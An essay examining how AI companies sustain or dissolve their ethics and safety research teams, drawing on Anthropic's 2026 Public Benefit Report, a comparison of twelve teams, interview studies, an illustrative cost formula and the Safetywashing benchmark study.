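Anthropic measures itself against its charter in the 2026 Public Benefit Report, the first of what it says will be an annual series. Delaware law requires such a statement only every two years, and only to shareholders. The company divides its mission into five goals. The first two are to solve "the technical problems of AI safety" and to make AI safety a universal practice supported by law. The other three are for AI to strengthen democracy and global stability, expand prosperity and human flourishing, and benefit everyone.

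Anthropic therefore uses "AI safety" in close to the narrow sense and puts most social-impact work under other headings. But the three other goals get six pages in total, the same as the two safety goals, so that work isn't an afterthought. A researcher who studies jobs or loneliness can say that her subject is part of the company's official purpose, whereas Meta's Responsible Innovation team had no corporate charter that covered its work.

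The separation has a drawback, though. The scaling policy, the board committee and the trust's right to approve some risk reports all apply to safety. A finding that Claude weakens people's judgement would come under "human flourishing", where Anthropic has described a hope but no threshold that would force it to act. The wording of these goals also encourages people to report good news. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei describes Claude helping health workers with an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and with pneumonia cases in Burkina Faso. These uses are worthwhile, but a team looking for inconvenient truths would give different examples.

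To support its wider goals, Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, Lichtenberg reports. If the company were valued at $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. One percent of that would pay nine researchers for nearly a century at $850,000 a year each, the top of the range Anthropic advertised in March. But the gift doesn't reserve any of the money for them, and their main complaint was about influence, which non-voting shares can't provide.

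The report ends with a commentary by the trustees. If Anthropic ever held back a study because it was bad for business, the trustees could tell the public there, provided someone had told them.

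## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic's trustees have not yet had to defend a research team in public, so the best evidence on what keeps such teams going is how companies have treated theirs. The table compares twelve teams. "Use to the product" means work that helped the company build, release or defend something it sells.

| Team | Subject | Separate or embedded | Freedom to publish | Use to the product | Trigger | Outcome |
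|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | Social effects of AI | Separate | Wide, until Google objected to one paper | Model cards, fixes to Gmail | The paper on large language models | Lost both leaders, got a new executive |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Bias in cropping and ranking | Separate | Wide | Better photo previews | New owner, mass layoffs | All but one lost their jobs |
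| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Harm from new products | Separate | Unclear | Advice to designers | Rush to release OpenAI's models | Shrank, then closed |
| Microsoft, Office of Responsible AI | Rules for the whole company | Separate | Company publishes a yearly report | Standards for reviews before release | None | Still operating |
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Harm from new products | Separate | Unclear | Advice before launch | Falling revenue | Closed, most staff due to move |
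| Meta, Responsible AI | Fairness and privacy | Separate, then embedded | Published system cards | Legal compliance | Race to build generative AI | Split between other groups |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Control of future systems | Separate | No known dispute | Little at the time | Leaders left, one over priorities | Closed, staff moved |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Policy for AGI | Separate | Too narrow for its head | Little | Its head left | Closed, staff moved |
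| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | The company's own purpose | Separate | Unclear | Little | Unclear | Closed, staff moved |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Catastrophic risk | Separate, now probably embedded | Unclear | Tests before release | Reorganisation | Disputed |
| OpenAI, economic research | Jobs | Separate | Disputed | Helps with politicians and customers | None | Still publishing |
| Anthropic, Societal Impacts | Effects on users and society | Separate, with growing ties to training | Wide, by its members' account | Finding abuse, improving Claude | None | Grew, then joined a larger institute |

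### Teams that made the news

Seven of the twelve teams have closed or all but disappeared, but that doesn't mean most such teams close. Most of them drew press coverage because they closed, or because someone left or leaked information. A team that quietly talks engineers out of bad ideas for years gives reporters little to write about. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes a similar gap in public knowledge. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so the public hears mostly about failures.

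There is also no figure for how often technology companies break up small teams of any kind. Suppose, to use a made-up number, that they broke up one in five every year for reasons unrelated to the team's subject. A team would then have a 41 percent chance of lasting four years (0.8 to the fourth power), and seven closures out of twelve would be unremarkable. Getting a real number would require listing every small research team at these companies in, say, 2020 and finding out what became of each. Companies have those records, but outsiders would have to piece them together from job pages and old papers.

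The cases can still count against an explanation, because one surviving team is enough to disprove the claim that companies always cut teams of that kind.

### Subject and structure

OpenAI's record seems to count against the suspicion among some people who study present harms that their teams are cut first because executives care more about distant catastrophes. OpenAI is the best test of this because it employed people working on present harms and people working on long-term risks at the same time. It dissolved three long-term risk teams over roughly the same period in which it said it was expanding its economic research and its staff changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which deal mostly with present harms, have also lasted.

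Long-term researchers might still fare better when their teams close, but these cases are weak evidence for that. Most of Superalignment's work continued elsewhere in OpenAI, while nearly everyone on Twitter's team lost their job. But most members of the Meta and Microsoft teams also moved to other jobs or were due to. Twitter was cutting half its workforce that week, which explains the difference better than the team's subject does. The table doesn't show that long-term teams do worse, either, because it leaves out some that have survived, such as Anthropic's alignment team.

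A second explanation is that separate teams are easy to cut. All seven of the lost teams were separate, but so are the three clear survivors. The table has no group that was embedded from the start, probably because embedded work can end without outsiders noticing. The closure of a separate team has a date and a number of people, but no one announces it when four people in a product group gradually stop testing for bias. Since Meta moved its Responsible AI staff into other groups, outsiders have had no good way to tell how many of them still work on fairness. It is unknown whether embedded work lasts any longer.

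### Costly findings and ordinary reshuffles

Google's attempt to stop the "Stochastic Parrots" paper fits the idea that companies turn on researchers whose findings threaten revenue. Superalignment and Mission Alignment don't fit it. Superalignment's experiments didn't make any product look bad, and the team was demanding chips. Mission Alignment had no known findings that threatened revenue. Some researchers have also published results that were awkward for their companies and kept their jobs. Anthropic's team reported that the company's classifiers were failing to detect pornography, and OpenAI helped to publish a study linking heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness.

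But a finding can embarrass a company without costing it much money. Twitter could stop cropping photographs at almost no expense, and Anthropic could improve its classifiers. As far as outsiders can tell, no team in the table has published a finding that made its company give up a large source of income. Companies might tolerate such a finding, researchers might avoid looking for one, or managers might stop the work early, but we can't tell which from the table.

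The most mundane explanation is that technology companies reorganise all the time. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), Sanna Ali interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. One, an intern who had three bosses in three months, said managers treated the company's structure like its website, making small changes whenever they thought a metric might improve.

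Ordinary reshuffling may well be enough to explain Mission Alignment, whose seven members moved without any known dispute. It could also explain much of what happened at Meta. It doesn't explain Google's ultimatum, Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities, or the pressure at Microsoft to release OpenAI's models quickly. Nor does it explain the direction of the moves. Meta put ethics staff into product groups, and no company in the table closed a product group to enlarge an ethics team.

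Reorganisations also hurt this kind of work more than most. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff usually can't order a change, so they depend on engineers and managers who trust them. A reorganisation can suddenly end those relationships.

Most of the lost teams had in common that the company could release its next product without them. Designers could ignore advice from Ethics and Society, and no product on sale needed Superalignment's research. Preparedness and Meta's Responsible AI team fit this pattern less well, because Preparedness tested models before release and the Responsible AI team helped Meta obey the law. Both companies kept the specialists and the tasks. Being useful may therefore protect the work and the people who do it better than it protects the team.

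### Launch dates and metrics

Interviews with people in these jobs help explain why usefulness matters so much. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's team, was one of the four researchers. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. Most interviewees described employers that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some had learned to use that pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out.

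Launch dates were a common obstacle. A former engineer told Ali that vice presidents had no reason to support an ethics team that got in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection meant missing the deadline. Ethics staff who joined a project at the design stage had a much easier time.

Metrics were another problem. The intern with three bosses worked at a company that made its money by keeping people on its platform. His job was to show that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. That required evidence about the future, and he never saw any that was strong enough, while a manager who wanted more clicks could simply count them.

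Metcalf and colleagues had heard much the same in 2019 from 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Their interviewees felt pressure to find ethical practices that wouldn't hurt profits. One said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it. An executive worried that a company would fall behind if it followed rules its rivals ignored.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, a single enthusiast often tested for bias in spare moments, or staff found a problem by chance. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialist jobs and regular testing, and in some companies good documentation now counts towards a person's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work a lower priority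 than other AI development. Staff still describe teams as badly understaffed and jobs in design and policy as insecure.

The count is of papers, not companies, and several papers may describe the same few large firms. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which closed one of the teams in the table, but the review's conclusion is so unflattering that they are unlikely to have softened it. The bigger limit is that 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviews are good evidence of what the work is like, but they can't show whether a company with a separate team releases fewer harmful products than one without.

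The interviews also include only people who were willing to talk. Ali contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

### Why teams drift towards the product

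A simple formula shows how these pressures might shape an executive's decision. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are made up. A company keeps a team if

sB + R > C + L

B is the public benefit of the team's work, and s is the share of that benefit that the company captures, for example because customers pay more for a better product. R is what the team adds to the company's reputation. C is what the team costs, and L is the value of the sales the company loses because of the team's findings.

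Suppose B is 20, s is 0.05, R is 1, C is 1 and L is 2. The company captures a benefit of 1 and gains 1 in reputation, for a total of 2. Its costs come to 3, so it cuts the team, even though the public benefit is 20 times the team's cost. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

| Case | sB + R | C + L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | Cut |
| The work also improves the product, so s rises to 0.15 | 4 | 3 | Keep |
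| The public benefit doubles to 40 | 3 | 3 | Not quite enough to keep |
| Product work replaces some public research, so s is 0.2 but B falls to 12 | 3.4 | 3 | Keep |
| The team avoids findings that would hurt sales, so L falls to 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Keep |

A team that doubles the public value of its research can still be cut. It is more likely to survive if it chooses projects the company can use, even if the public benefit falls from 20 to 12. This can happen without anyone ordering it, because a manager who wants to protect her staff will notice which projects executives ask about and propose more of those the next year.

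There is some evidence of this drift. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Interviewees had the most success when they could present a change as a way to meet regulation or improve the product. Concerns that fitted neither were much harder to act on. One of Ali's interviewees had almost stopped using the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Meta's Responsible AI team had moved towards legal compliance before the company split it up, and Anthropic has advertised for a social-impact researcher to help improve Claude.

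The drift can do a lot of good. A chatbot that handles a suicidal user well does more good than an unread paper about chatbots and suicide. But some questions get lost, namely those whose answer might be that people should use the product less or that the company shouldn't have built it. Several people told Ali about cases where the best solution was not to use AI at all.

The last row of the table may be the most worrying. If a company blocks its researchers' awkward papers, it loses fewer sales and has less reason to cut the team, so the team survives but the public learns less from it. Google, for example, kept a large responsible AI staff after it tightened its control over publication.

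The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker, but it is still unclear who at Google decided to stop the paper. It also assumes that executives care about the public benefit only when they can profit from it. That makes it hard to explain Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and founders who value a team for its own sake can keep it at a loss for years. Companies can only guess at the reputation term until something goes wrong. Google, for example, probably didn't expect thousands of people to sign a letter about one researcher.

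Finally, outside pressure can change a team's position without the team doing anything. Customers may start asking how a model reaches its decisions, and some of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review found that this was enough to win support for work on explaining models. A new law can make it expensive not to have certain staff, but it protects only the work it requires. If a law requires a bias test for hiring software, the person who runs the test is fairly safe, but the law doesn't help a colleague who studies loneliness.

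### Safetywashing

A team whose work shifts towards the product may keep its name, and the company may still call its work safety. This can become safetywashing, or presenting ordinary product or capability work as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to detect it by checking whether popular safety tests measure anything besides how capable a model is.

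The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine these into one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A result of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

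| Safety test | What it measures | Match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
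| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability matched each other by 67.5 percent on average. So about half of the safety tests, including the common ones for alignment, were mostly measuring capability. A company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores on these tests as an improvement in safety. Larger models didn't automatically do well on most of the bias tests. On this evidence, a company would find it easier to pass off gains in capability as progress on alignment than as progress on fairness.

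Even a good bias test can mislead if a company uses the wrong part of it. BBQ also includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, to check whether the model can read. Scores on those questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind had cited them as a measure of safety.

An improvement can be worthwhile even if the test measuring it closely tracks capability. If more capable models repeat fewer myths, their users are better off. But the company would have made that improvement anyway, so it is weak evidence that a safety team achieved anything. Ren and colleagues compared different models with each other, whereas researchers usually test a new safety method by applying it to one model and looking for a change. That can reveal a real effect even on a test that tracks capability. The models Ren and colleagues compared date from 2024 or earlier, so the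 exact figures will have changed.

Safetywashing can happen without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues blame public relations and the wish to please funders, but they also describe "safety by association", in which people assume that whatever a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produces is safety research. This assumption makes the drift towards product work hard to see from outside. A safety team could spend a year making a chatbot more helpful, and anyone counting its staff and papers would conclude that the company was investing more in safety.

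### Inside or outside

A researcher who wants to study how AI affects people can join a company, which has the data, or stay outside and avoid working for an employer with a product to protect. Participants at a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues thought that people inside companies had more information, while outside groups could apply pressure more freely because they had no job to lose.

Insiders have a large advantage in data, as Twitter's study of its timeline showed. They also have more chips and can get a fault fixed before it reaches the public. Strauss and colleagues found that the six universities in their sample had published 795 papers on safety and reliability, compared with 383 from the companies, before dividing credit for joint papers. But other researchers cited the safety papers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than those of any single university, so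 someone who wants to influence how others make models safer may do best at a company.

Independence is harder to measure, because rejected papers don't show much of what a researcher gives up. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, mostly studying how advanced AI might develop and go wrong, before he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he was speaking only for himself and that he had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations. This is an ordinary courtesy, and there is no sign that it did harm. But one of the two organisations was a funder, so a researcher who leaves the industry still deals with people who have an interest in what they write.

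Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access for questions that outsiders can't answer without a company's private records. Approved academics would get limited samples of usage data, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would also need some legal protection, because logs that help researchers could also help someone suing the company.

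Researchers who want to stop a model flattering its users should therefore probably work where people train it, while those who want to know whether the product should exist in its present form are better placed outside, provided they can get the data. The outside researchers who used Anthropic's Clio had almost both data and independence, but Anthropic can decide whether to invite anyone again.
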